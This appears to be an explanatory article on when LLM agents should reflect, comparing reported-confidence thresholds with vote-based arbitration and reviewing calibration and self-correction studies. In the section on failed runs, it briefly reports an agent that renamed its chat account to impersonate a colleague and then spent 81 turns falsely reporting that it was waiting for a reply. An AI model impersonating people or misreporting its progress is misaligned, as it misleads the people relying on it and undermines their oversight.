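# Verbalised uncertainty and vote-based arbitration as triggers for reflection in LLM agents

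## Why an agent needs a rule for when to reflect

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is such a model working in a loop, where it chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again. The actions may be clicks on a web page, database queries, pieces of code or messages to a person. Each choice of action is a step, and the whole run of a task is an episode. At any step the agent can carry out the first action the model proposes, or it can use more computation to review that action and perhaps replace it. Researchers call this extra computation reflection, and the rule that decides which steps receive it is the trigger. Some triggers are based on how sure the model says it is, and others on whether several sampled actions agree.

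Suppose a user asks an agent to book two seats on a morning train for 12 June. The agent enters the two cities on the rail company's site, opens the calendar, which shows May, and clicks on 12 without changing the month. It then compares the morning trains, picks the cheapest, finds two seats side by side, fills in the passengers' names and pays. Each of these later steps is right for the page the agent is on, but the tickets are for the wrong month. One more click at the calendar would have fixed the mistake, but fixing it after payment requires a refund.

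*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop mathematically. The model draws its action $A_i$ from a probability distribution that depends on the previous state $E_{i-1}$ and the latest observation $O_{i-1}$. The action changes the state, and the next observation $O_i$ depends on both the action and the new state. The state contains the log of every earlier turn and any changes the agent has made to outside databases. So the wrong click stays in the state, and every later action depends on it.

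In failed runs of real systems, the error often occurs long before the failure becomes visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one released log, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A language model annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so the figures don't show how often agents recover from an early error.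 They do suggest that a review near the start of a run could often have used evidence that was already available.

### Early forms of reflection

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), one of the two usual starting points, has the agent reflect after a failed attempt. The model turns feedback from that attempt, such as a game score or a failed software test, into a short written summary, and the program adds the summary to the context of the next attempt without changing the model's weights. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the method beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points within 12 rounds.

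Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in the same year, works within a single attempt. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) describes it as a cycle in which separate model calls write, criticise and rewrite an answer until the text stops changing.

Reflexion and Self-Refine don't have to pick a step at which to reflect, because Reflexion waits for an episode to fail and Self-Refine reviews whatever the model has written. The agent buying train tickets can't wait for a failure, because it would see no sign of one until the money was spent. Reflections can also be wrong, and a wrong one may last. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that mistakenly concludes that a certain software call always returns errors. The agent then avoids the call, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its belief.

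### The case against constant reflection

The simplest rule would be to reflect at every step. If a review takes as much compute as a proposal, this doubles the compute, and the reviews lengthen the text the model must read later. The extra compute may not improve results either. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B on a graph-search puzzle and on Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft. They had the model write out a plan before every action, at fixed intervals of several actions, or never. Performance peaked at intermediate intervals and declined as planning became more frequent. In the puzzle, the agent that planned before every action doubled back the most. Planning looks ahead, whereas reflection reviews a proposal, but both raise the question of how often to stop and think. The team also tried telling models to plan only when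 necessary, but the models often planned either always or never, so this instruction was not an adequate replacement for a rule.

Huang tested something closer to actual reflection by having two models of about 70 billion parameters complete a five-point checklist every three steps. Neither model did better with the checklist than without it on any of six kinds of task. Huang audited 100 reflections and found that 90 were formulaic notes that everything was on track. The checklist changed one answer across 120 runs. For one of the models, the reflections used up so much space that a quarter of the runs ended early. Both models are well behind the current best, and each comparison rests on ten problems per task. Still, the failure is instructive because a review that almost never changes anything uses up space with almost no chance of improving the result.

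Reflecting on every answer can make a model less accurate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, with no outside feedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% correct to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure because the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on the mathematics problems. The answer key served as a perfect trigger for reflection, because it ensured that the models revised only wrong answers. Without it, they could not reliably tell which answers were wrong.

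Later work has qualified this result. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and found that self-correction raised pooled scores on every benchmark. The gains were largest where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. On puzzles that ask for values satisfying a logical formula, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6%, and models turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on harder reasoning tasks. But in the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score dropped. Some of an agent's steps are easy to check and others are not. For example, an agent can easily check on the page whether the calendar shows June, but not whether the traveller would prefer a later, faster train.

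In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models and counted the wrong answers that revision fixed separately from the right answers it spoiled. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though it spoiled 19.1% of the answers that the model had first got right. On BoolQ, the larger Llama-3.1-70B fixed 122 wrong answers and spoiled 159 right ones. Models that are better at answering are not always better at correcting their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate abilities, reports that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one.

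These experiments concern single answers. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied whole episodes on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated phone apps. It replayed runs and inserted one corrective message at a random step. The messages came from four sources, including the agent's own reflection. On runs that had originally succeeded, every kind of message lowered the average score, by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that loss probably comes from rerunning the agent, since a rerun can take a different course, but interrupting an agent that is doing well still risks lowering its score.

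Newer reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before they answer, already reflect unprompted, but their habits are a poor guide to where reflection will change anything. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning of four such models on four sets of mathematics problems and found that reflection often took up a third or more of the steps. For all four models, the share was highest on MATH500, which is easier than the competition problems also tested, although a long solution to a hard problem may contain more reflection in total. In the model that the paper describes in most detail, 40 to 58% of reflections were rechecks of an earlier result, and roughly 85 to 95% of those rechecks only confirmed it. Suppressing rechecks that were judged unnecessary from past experience reduced the generated text by up to 20.3% without lowering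 accuracy.

### Two triggers

The first family of triggers uses reported confidence, the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is, also called verbalised confidence or verbalised uncertainty. The model outputs a value with each proposed action, such as 0.55 for the click on 12, and the program starts reflection if that value is below a threshold, such as 0.8. As Oh and colleagues stress, the method adds little text per step and works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden.

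The other family relies on disagreement among several candidate actions that the program samples from the model for the same step. Five samples might give three clicks on 12, one click on the arrow to the next month and one attempt to type the date, a vote split of 3-1-1. If the candidates agree, the agent acts. If they disagree enough, the program calls an arbiter, a further model call that sees the candidates and picks one. Two common measures of disagreement are the margin, which is the leader's share of the votes minus the runner-up's (here 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4), and the entropy, which is zero for a unanimous vote and grows as the votes spread. The drawback is that the program must draw several samples at every step, even when it doesn't call the arbiter.

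### What a useful trigger requires

*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that both designs assume more uncertainty means more benefit from extra computation. For either design to work, low confidence or a split vote must occur more often at wrong steps than at right ones. The signal must also vary enough to cross a threshold. In the experiments behind *From Uncertainty to Action*, Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, reported a confidence of exactly 1.0 at 86% of its steps, and no threshold can separate those steps from one another. Finally, reflection must fix more errors than it introduces at the steps the trigger selects.

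The balance between repair and damage has a simple form. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write $p$ for the share of cases that would fail if left alone, $r$ for the share of those failures that an intervention repairs, and $d$ for the share of successes that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only when $p > d/(r+d)$. Llama-3.1-70B's result on BoolQ shows the formula at work. Revision repaired 35.0% of wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of right ones, which sounds like a good trade. The break-even point is 5.4/(35.0 + 5.4), or about 13.5%. But the model had got only 10.7% of its answers wrong, so revising everything lost accuracy. A trigger that picked out a group of answers with, say, 30% errors would have turned the same revision procedure into a gain, provided the two rates held within that group.

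Predicting failures more accurately does not guarantee that intervening will help. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small separate critic model to predict whether an agent would fail. Given one example from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic assigned the higher risk to the failed one about 94% of the time. When its warnings were used to interrupt an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1, success on a question-answering benchmark fell from 64.0% to 38.5, even in the best of four variants. In a pilot on ALFWorld with a different agent, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. That agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention improved its success rate by 2.8 points in the full test.

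The link between uncertainty and benefit can reverse from one model to another. Li and colleagues measured how spread out a model's probabilities for its next words were, and compared this with the gain from using extra computation to try alternative actions. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, the correlation was −0.16 with Phi-3.5 and +0.43 with Llama-3.1. They explain that uncertainty has two sources. An agent may have several workable options, in which case comparing them helps, or it may lack information, in which case more thinking doesn't help. For example, if the traveller never named a date, the agent can't work it out by reflecting and should ask.

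### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are easily confused properties of a confidence signal. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. For example, a calibrated model gets 70% of the steps right when it reports a confidence of 0.7. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks successes above failures, regardless of the exact confidence values.

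Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It is the average gap between mean confidence and success rate across bins of steps grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of steps, and a perfect score is 0. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

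The measures can diverge widely, as in an invented example of ten steps, seven right and three wrong. One signal is 0.70 at every step, while the other is far too high but varies from step to step.

| Step | Outcome | Constant signal | Inflated signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 2 | right | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 4 | right | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 5 | right | 0.70 | 0.96 |
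| 6 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 7 | right | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 8 | right | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 10 | right | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| **ECE** (bins 0.1 wide) | | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The constant signal is useless as a trigger, even though it has perfect calibration and a better Brier score than the inflated signal. Because it is always 0.70, a trigger that fires below a set threshold will fire at every step if the threshold is above 0.70, and never otherwise. The inflated signal averages 0.95 for an agent that is right 70% of the time, but a trigger that fires below 0.95 selects all three wrong steps and only one right one. Suppose reflection repairs 40% of wrong steps and spoils 20% of right ones. Reflecting at all ten steps then repairs 1.2 steps and spoils 1.4 on average, a small net loss. Reflecting only at the four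 selected steps also repairs 1.2 on average but spoils only 0.2.

Recalibration cannot make up for a critic's inability to tell risky cases from safe ones. Vasudev and colleagues rescaled their critic's probabilities with a standard correction for overconfidence, which changed how often the critic crossed its fixed threshold of 0.6 but not which cases it ranked as riskier. For an agent built on GLM-4.7, the correction reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.355 to 0.150. On the question-answering benchmark, that agent succeeded 70.3% of the time without the critic. When the critic could undo the agent's last action, the agent succeeded 70.3% of the time with the raw probabilities and 68.7% with the corrected ones.

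## Reported confidence: how it is asked for and what it reflects

A reflection trigger based on reported confidence needs a number that drops at the steps where the agent is wrong. Whether a model can provide one depends partly on how the prompt asks for it. "Confidence" may refer to the agent's next action, the state of the episode or the final result, and the right number can differ for each.

### Confidence in what?

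Suppose the agent buying train tickets has picked a morning train for 12 May and is about to click on two adjacent seats. If it is asked whether this action is right, 0.95 would be a fair answer, because the click is right for the current page. If it is asked whether the episode is still on course, the fair answer is close to zero, because the user wanted 12 June. If it is asked whether the task will succeed, the answer depends on whether it will notice the date before it pays, and 0.4 might be fair if the site first shows a summary of the booking.

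If the action is doubtful, the agent should consider other actions. If the episode is off course, it should reread its log, because choosing better seats won't help. A low chance of success may only mean that the task is hard, perhaps because the morning trains are nearly full, and in that case warning the user is more useful than reflection. A program that asks only about the action gets a reported confidence of 0.95 when the agent chooses seats, and probably at the payment page too.

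Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, defines action confidence as the model's estimate that its chosen action moves the task towards completion, given its current understanding of the task. Because the estimate depends on that understanding, an agent that has misunderstood the task can report high confidence without contradicting itself. Matsnev therefore has the model separately rate, from 0 to 1, whether the user's request leaves anything out. A rating of 0 means that the request has exactly one correct reading, 0.5 that the model would have to guess a preference, and 1 that critical details are missing. The agent must ask the user for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or higher.

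Matsnev tested GPT-5.1 and four other models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail (for example, "put a mug somewhere"). The extra question raised the average F1 for spotting incomplete requests by about 0.28 compared with a single confidence score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The new prompt also pressed the models to look for missing details, so asking for a separate number may not explain the whole gain. Even with the extra question, GPT-5.1 reached only 0.15 on the shopping tasks.

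### Forms and timing of the answer

Most prompts ask for confidence as a number from 0 to 1, a number from 0 to 10 or a percentage. Others ask the model to choose a phrase from a fixed list, which the program converts into a number. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", with values spaced evenly between 0 and 1. They had six open-weight chat models rate all four options of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For five of the six models, phrases gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than percentages. With Gemma 3 27B, the ECE was 0.46 with phrases and 0.68 with percentages, though both are very poor.

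An agent usually puts its answer in a tagged field, a labelled part of the output that the program can find and read. Matsnev prompts the model for reasoning, then an action, then a confidence from 0 to 1, and finally a written explanation. The explanation must cover the model's reasons for confidence, its reasons for doubt, any information that may be missing and the other actions it considered. In the calendar example, the model might write that the page may still be showing May. A reviewer would learn where to look from that, but not from 0.55 alone. The program can discard the number and the explanation, or keep them in the agent's history so that the agent can take the earlier doubt into account in later steps.

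A question placed before the action can only concern the request or the situation, because there is no action to rate yet. Matsnev places the question about the request there, so that the answer can stop the agent from acting. The way to rate the action itself that uses the least compute is to ask for the action and then a confidence number in a single output. Models write from left to right, so the number can take the action into account only if it comes second. The builder can also make a separate call afterwards that shows the model its proposed action and asks for a rating. This uses more compute but gives the builder control over how the program presents the action.

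Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 18 percentage points on the percentage scale and 27 on the phrase scale. On the percentage scale, the difference was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but under 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's, which improved both the ECE and the Brier score. An agent's program could do the same with a proposed click, but this would help a reflection trigger only if confidence fell more for wrong steps than for right ones.

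The wording of the confidence question also affects the reported number. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares seven versions that vary the scale and the key term, such as "probability" or "certainty". Rewording the confidence question gave a stability score of 0.913, against 0.986 for rewording only the request for an answer. Rewording may change the order of the scores less than their exact values. *Look It Up* (2025) reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between two wordings for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 queries. Different wordings may also share an internal mechanism. In a small Qwen model, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies the ten internal components most closely linked to inflated confidence, and six to eight of them reappeared under each of three rewordings. A builder who changes the question should still recheck the threshold, because all the scores can shift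 together even when the correlation is strong.

### Why builders choose it over other signals

Reported confidence is easy to confuse with token probability and agreement among samples. A model writes text in short pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. When the agent proposes to click on 12, the token "12" might have a probability of 0.9, which shows how strongly the model favours that token, not how likely the click is to be right. Agreement among samples is the share of candidate actions that match, so it is 0.6 if three of five are clicks on 12. Reported confidence is text that the model writes, and it could be 0.95 for the same click. Nothing in the way a model produces text forces the three values to match.

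Reported confidence is appealing mostly for practical reasons. It works through closed interfaces and takes fewer model calls than sampling several candidates, since drawing five candidates at each of 50 steps takes 250 calls instead of 50. Matsnev points out that a separately trained predictor needs past runs labelled as successes or failures, which a builder may not have. Only reported confidence can come with a reason in plain language.

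The idea of asking a model for its confidence took shape between 2022 and 2023, in work that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether a proposed answer was true and measured the probability of the token "true", a method known as P(True). Lin and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model to write down a probability that tracked how often it was right. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models already tuned for chat could do this on request, and that their written scores were better calibrated than their token probabilities, which made the method attractive for closed systems. Xiong and colleagues (2023) showed that the written scores tended to be too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express certainty.

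The advantage Tian and colleagues reported does not hold over every method that uses token probabilities. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, P(True) had a lower ECE than written percentages for all six chat models. A builder who can see token probabilities therefore has reason to try both.

### When the model forms its judgement

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might evaluate an answer as it finishes writing it and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The team altered the activations at chosen tokens and observed how the confidence rating changed.

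The important token was the line break straight after the answer. The model processes this token before the words that ask for a rating, so anything stored there cannot be a response to that request. The team first found the direction in which activations differed between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. Adding this direction at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, the same kind of change worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the information moves from the line break to that later token. The team also copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same.

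They also cut connections between tokens. When they cut off the position that produces the rating from the question and the answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. When they cut it off from the line break, up to 21% changed. So the model seems to evaluate the answer on finishing it and retrieve that evaluation later. Most ratings stayed the same even after the second cut, so there are probably other routes as well, as the team acknowledges. They found broadly the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

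The stored evaluation also contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak connection across 30 models and eight classification tasks, with an average correlation of 0.135 between a model's stated confidence and the probability of its chosen answer. This is partly because many models gave almost the same high score every time. Ratings that varied more followed the probabilities better, though this did not make them well calibrated.

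These findings favour asking an agent for its confidence in an action after it has written the action, because a number requested beforehand cannot draw on an evaluation the model has yet to make. The findings also mean that a closed model's reported confidence is a poor substitute for its hidden token probabilities. Reported confidence may contain different information, but not necessarily better information. The AUROC for distinguishing Gemma's correct trivia answers from its incorrect ones was 0.74 for reported confidence and 0.76 for token probabilities.

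### Finding errors and fixing them

A useful trigger has to identify which steps contain errors and which of those reflection can improve. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed the model each answer, asked whether it was correct, and requested a second attempt. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

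Gemma approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, reported confidence predicted which ones the model would flag, with an AUROC of 0.74. Token probabilities did no better than guessing, at 0.48, so reported confidence held information here that they lacked.

When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was correct only about a third of the time, and reported confidence barely predicted which replacements would be correct (AUROC 0.52). A simple classifier trained on the activations after the answer reached 0.61, so the activations contained slightly more information about this than the reported confidence did. Developers using a closed model cannot access those activations.

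Reflecting only when reported confidence is low can raise $p$, the failure rate in the break-even formula, by selecting steps with more errors. If Gemma's results carry over to agents, this selection does little to raise $r$, the repair rate, so an agent may correctly doubt a click and then replace it with another wrong one.

### Whether confidence drives behaviour

A report of a model's internal confidence would be of limited use for deciding when the model should stop and think if that confidence had no effect on what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied whether it has an effect by letting models decline questions. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, then saw them again with an added option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6%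 of the questions, and was more likely to decline those where its token probabilities in the first round had shown less confidence.

That is only a correlation, so the researchers intervened directly on Gemma's activations across 500 questions. Without intervention, the model declined to answer 28.2% of the time. It declined 66.5% of the time when they pushed its activations towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% under the low-confidence push and 53.7% under the high-confidence push.

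This is strong evidence that internal confidence affects behaviour, at least in Gemma. However, the researchers derived the direction of the push from token probabilities, so the experiment does not show that the written number has the same influence. The evidence on the written number is correlational. In all four models, the number helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after controlling for token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

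It is safer to have the model report its confidence as a number, and let the program compare that number with a threshold, than to tell the model to reflect whenever it is less than 80% sure. In the last part of the experiment, the team told the models to decline if their confidence was below a stated level, and varied that level. When GPT-4o's confidence, measured by its token probabilities, was 80%, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a stated level of only 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the first version of the instruction and needed a different wording.

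### Commitment and correctness

Reported confidence predicts a model's behaviour well and its correctness less well, which raises doubt about what it measures. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight models, four of them reasoning models, and four question-answering benchmarks. Each model answered a question and, in a separate call, rated its confidence without knowing that another decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to submit it to a user or say "I don't know".

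Kumaran calculated two AUROCs from the same confidence ratings, one for how well they separated right answers from wrong ones and one for how well they separated submitted answers from withheld ones. Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for submission was higher by 0.16 on average. For confidence derived from token probabilities, the average difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

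Ratings could predict submission better than correctness even if they were purely estimates of correctness. If the model submitted every answer rated above some cut-off, the ratings would predict submission almost perfectly. They would predict correctness less well, because some answers with low ratings are right and some with high ratings are wrong. Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. For the four models without extended reasoning, what remained still predicted submission, with a median AUROC of 0.64 on the scale of phrases, but predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49. The ratings therefore seem to partly reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer, which has little to do with whether the answer is right.

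This argument holds only if token probabilities are a good proxy for the evidence behind an answer. They plausibly are in the models without extended reasoning, where their AUROCs for predicting correctness ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the ratings. The case is weaker for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of thought and the probability of the final token reflects less of it. In these models, the ratings predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. The gap still appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark, but its cause is less certain.

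Activations in Gemma 4 31B support the commitment reading. Kumaran recorded them straight after the model had answered, before any mention of submitting or withholding the answer. A classifier trained on them predicted which of the two the model would later choose with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROC for the later choice was 0.68, so most of this readiness to commit appears only once the model has answered. Kumaran also isolated the part of the reported-confidence direction that was unrelated to token probabilities. Shifting the activations along this part towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers.

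This evidence comes from single questions, but it suggests that low reported confidence marks a step the agent is already prepared to take back. If the agent has overlooked the word "May" above the calendar, it has no reason to take back its click on 12 and will probably report high confidence. The trigger then fails to fire at the step where a review would help most. Matsnev similarly suggests that all five models in the agent tests were overconfident because an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. In Kumaran's experiments, the ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance, but less reliably than their success at predicting the model's behaviour would suggest.

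### How asking changes the answer

Asking a model how confident it is can affect its later output, because both the question and the reply become part of the text the model works from. If an agent writes that it is only 60% sure and the program keeps this in the history, the agent's next step is based partly on that statement of doubt.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, examined one possible consequence. They gave six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions from three datasets, covering general facts, medicine and hate speech. The models then read up to four rounds of arguments that GPT-4o had written for the wrong answer. After each round, the researchers checked the model's position with a separate question kept out of the conversation. They defined robustness as the percentage of questions on which persuasion did not turn a correct answer into a wrong one.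 In one version of the experiment the models only answered, and in the other they also gave a confidence score from 0 to 5.

Asking models to state confidence scores lowered average robustness in 12 of the 18 pairs of model and dataset. The team had expected the scores to help, because people who repeatedly state an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. GPT-4o-mini lost 18.7 percentage points on average, and Qwen 2.5-72B became less robust under every persuasion strategy on every dataset. Some smaller models became more robust, and Mistral 7B gained 36.3 points on the general facts when the arguments came without added tactics. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a score may bring out hidden doubts, or that producing it may interfere with holding on to the answer. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and it includes no frontier models. The effect can be large in either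 direction, so builders cannot assume that asking for a score leaves robustness unchanged.

Agents also read text meant to persuade them to take a particular action, such as a seller's message or a banner on a web page. Whether a confidence field makes them easier to mislead has not been tested, but there is some evidence from ordinary tasks. Averaged over five benchmarks and five models, Matsnev's agents succeeded on 28.6% of tasks when the program discarded their confidence reports, 27.8% when it kept the reports in the history, and 27.0% when the agents also had to rate the completeness of the request. Matsnev attributes the decline to competing demands on the model's reasoning. However, with 100 tasks for each combination, a drop of this size could be due to chance, and success rose in some cases and fell in others. Keeping the reports in the history raised GPT-5.1's success at shopping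 from 31.9% to 41.8%, while the extra question lowered its success on simulated websites from 30.4% to 19.2%. Every agent reported some form of confidence, so these results do not measure the effect of asking for confidence at all.

Simply asking a model for its confidence seems to be harmless in single-turn classification, since accuracy stayed the same when Zhang and colleagues removed the question from their prompts. The risk is probably greater in a long episode, where each report can influence many later steps. Huang and colleagues recommend separating the monitoring of uncertainty from the generation of answers. In an agent, that would mean asking for the number in a separate call and leaving the reply out of the history. The extra call takes more compute, which removes some of the appeal of reported confidence, and the agent can no longer use its earlier confidence reports in later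 steps.

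## Reflection triggered by low reported confidence

Agentic Uncertainty Quantification (AUQ), which Jiaxin Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce published in January 2026, is a complete reflection system that uses reported confidence and requires no training. While reported confidence stays high, the agent acts on its first idea. When it drops below a threshold, the agent tries the step again, starting from its own explanation of its doubt.

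### One step of the algorithm

At each step the agent writes its reasoning, an action, a confidence from 0 to 1 and the kind of explanation that Matsnev's prompt requires. If the confidence is at or above the threshold, which is 0.85 by default, the program carries out the action, and the step takes one model call.

If the reported confidence is too low, the program writes a reflection prompt containing the confidence, the explanation, the task and its history, and the agent's full first response. The prompt also includes an instruction to write a new response that addresses the stated concerns. Using the explanation is the main difference from simply telling a model to check its work.

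The program sends this prompt three times in parallel. The model makes its first proposal at temperature 0, where it picks the most probable next token. The reflections run at 0.7, which adds some randomness so that the three paths can differ. If the confidence on a path is still below the threshold, the model criticises and revises its answer again, for up to three rounds. One low-confidence step can therefore take nine extra calls.

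The Salesforce team illustrates this with an ALFWorld task in which the agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. The agent found the bowl on a desk, but there was no lamp. An ordinary agent kept looking at the desk and picking up the bowl until it reached the limit of 50 steps. When the AUQ agent was about to look around the desk again, it reported a confidence of 0.8 and explained that another look was unlikely to reveal the lamp. The three paths were to examine the desk, try a side table or try a shelf. The program chose the shelf, and a few steps later the agent found a lamp at a dresser and finished the task.

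### Confidence-weighted agreement

To choose among the paths, the program adds up the confidence behind each distinct action $a$:

$$S(a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} c_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the action on path $i$ and $c_i$ is its reported confidence. The action with the highest total wins. Dividing by the number of paths gives an equivalent score, the share of paths that chose the action multiplied by their mean confidence. In ALFWorld and WebShop, two actions count as the same if their text matches after the program removes differences in capitals and stray spaces. For research plans, where the same idea can take many wordings, the program asks a model whether two plans follow the same strategy.

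Suppose the agent buying train tickets proposes the click on 12 with a confidence of 0.55, and the three reflections come back as follows.

| Path | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | click the arrow to the next month | 0.80 |
| 2 | click on 12 | 0.95 |
| 3 | click the arrow to the next month | 0.70 |

The arrow scores 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50 and the click on 12 scores 0.95, so the agent moves to June. With only three paths, the weights rarely matter when two agree, because the third can win only if its confidence exceeds their combined confidence, which is impossible if both are above 0.5. In practice, the rule is a majority vote, with reported confidence as the tie-break when all three paths differ, as they did in the search for the lamp.

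That tie-break requires confidence to rank several answers to the same question, which is harder than telling easy questions from hard ones. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, measured this for nine open-weight models on mathematics and reasoning questions. When models wrote a confidence score from 0 to 100, the right answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 62.3% for P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true.

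Taubenfeld and colleagues use an invented example to explain why good calibration doesn't help here. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and it reports 0.95 confidence in every answer to an easy question and 0.05 in every answer to a hard one. Its calibration is perfect, but the scores can't distinguish between two answers to the same question. In their tests, the best-calibrated form of confidence, a written 0 or 1, was the least useful for weighting votes.

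Even a weak ranking can save some computation. With ten samples weighted by written scores, the models matched the accuracy of an unweighted vote among 14.4 samples on average. The team first passed the scores through a formula that can exaggerate small differences between them:

$$\tilde c_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/T)}.$$

A large $T$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small $T$ gives almost all the weight to the most confident answer. If $T$ is 0.1 in the calendar example, the weights become 0.17, 0.77 and 0.06, and the wrong click wins by 0.77 to 0.23. The team therefore tuned $T$ for each model on a separate set of questions. AUQ uses the raw numbers, which gives up some of the possible gain but limits the damage from one overconfident path.

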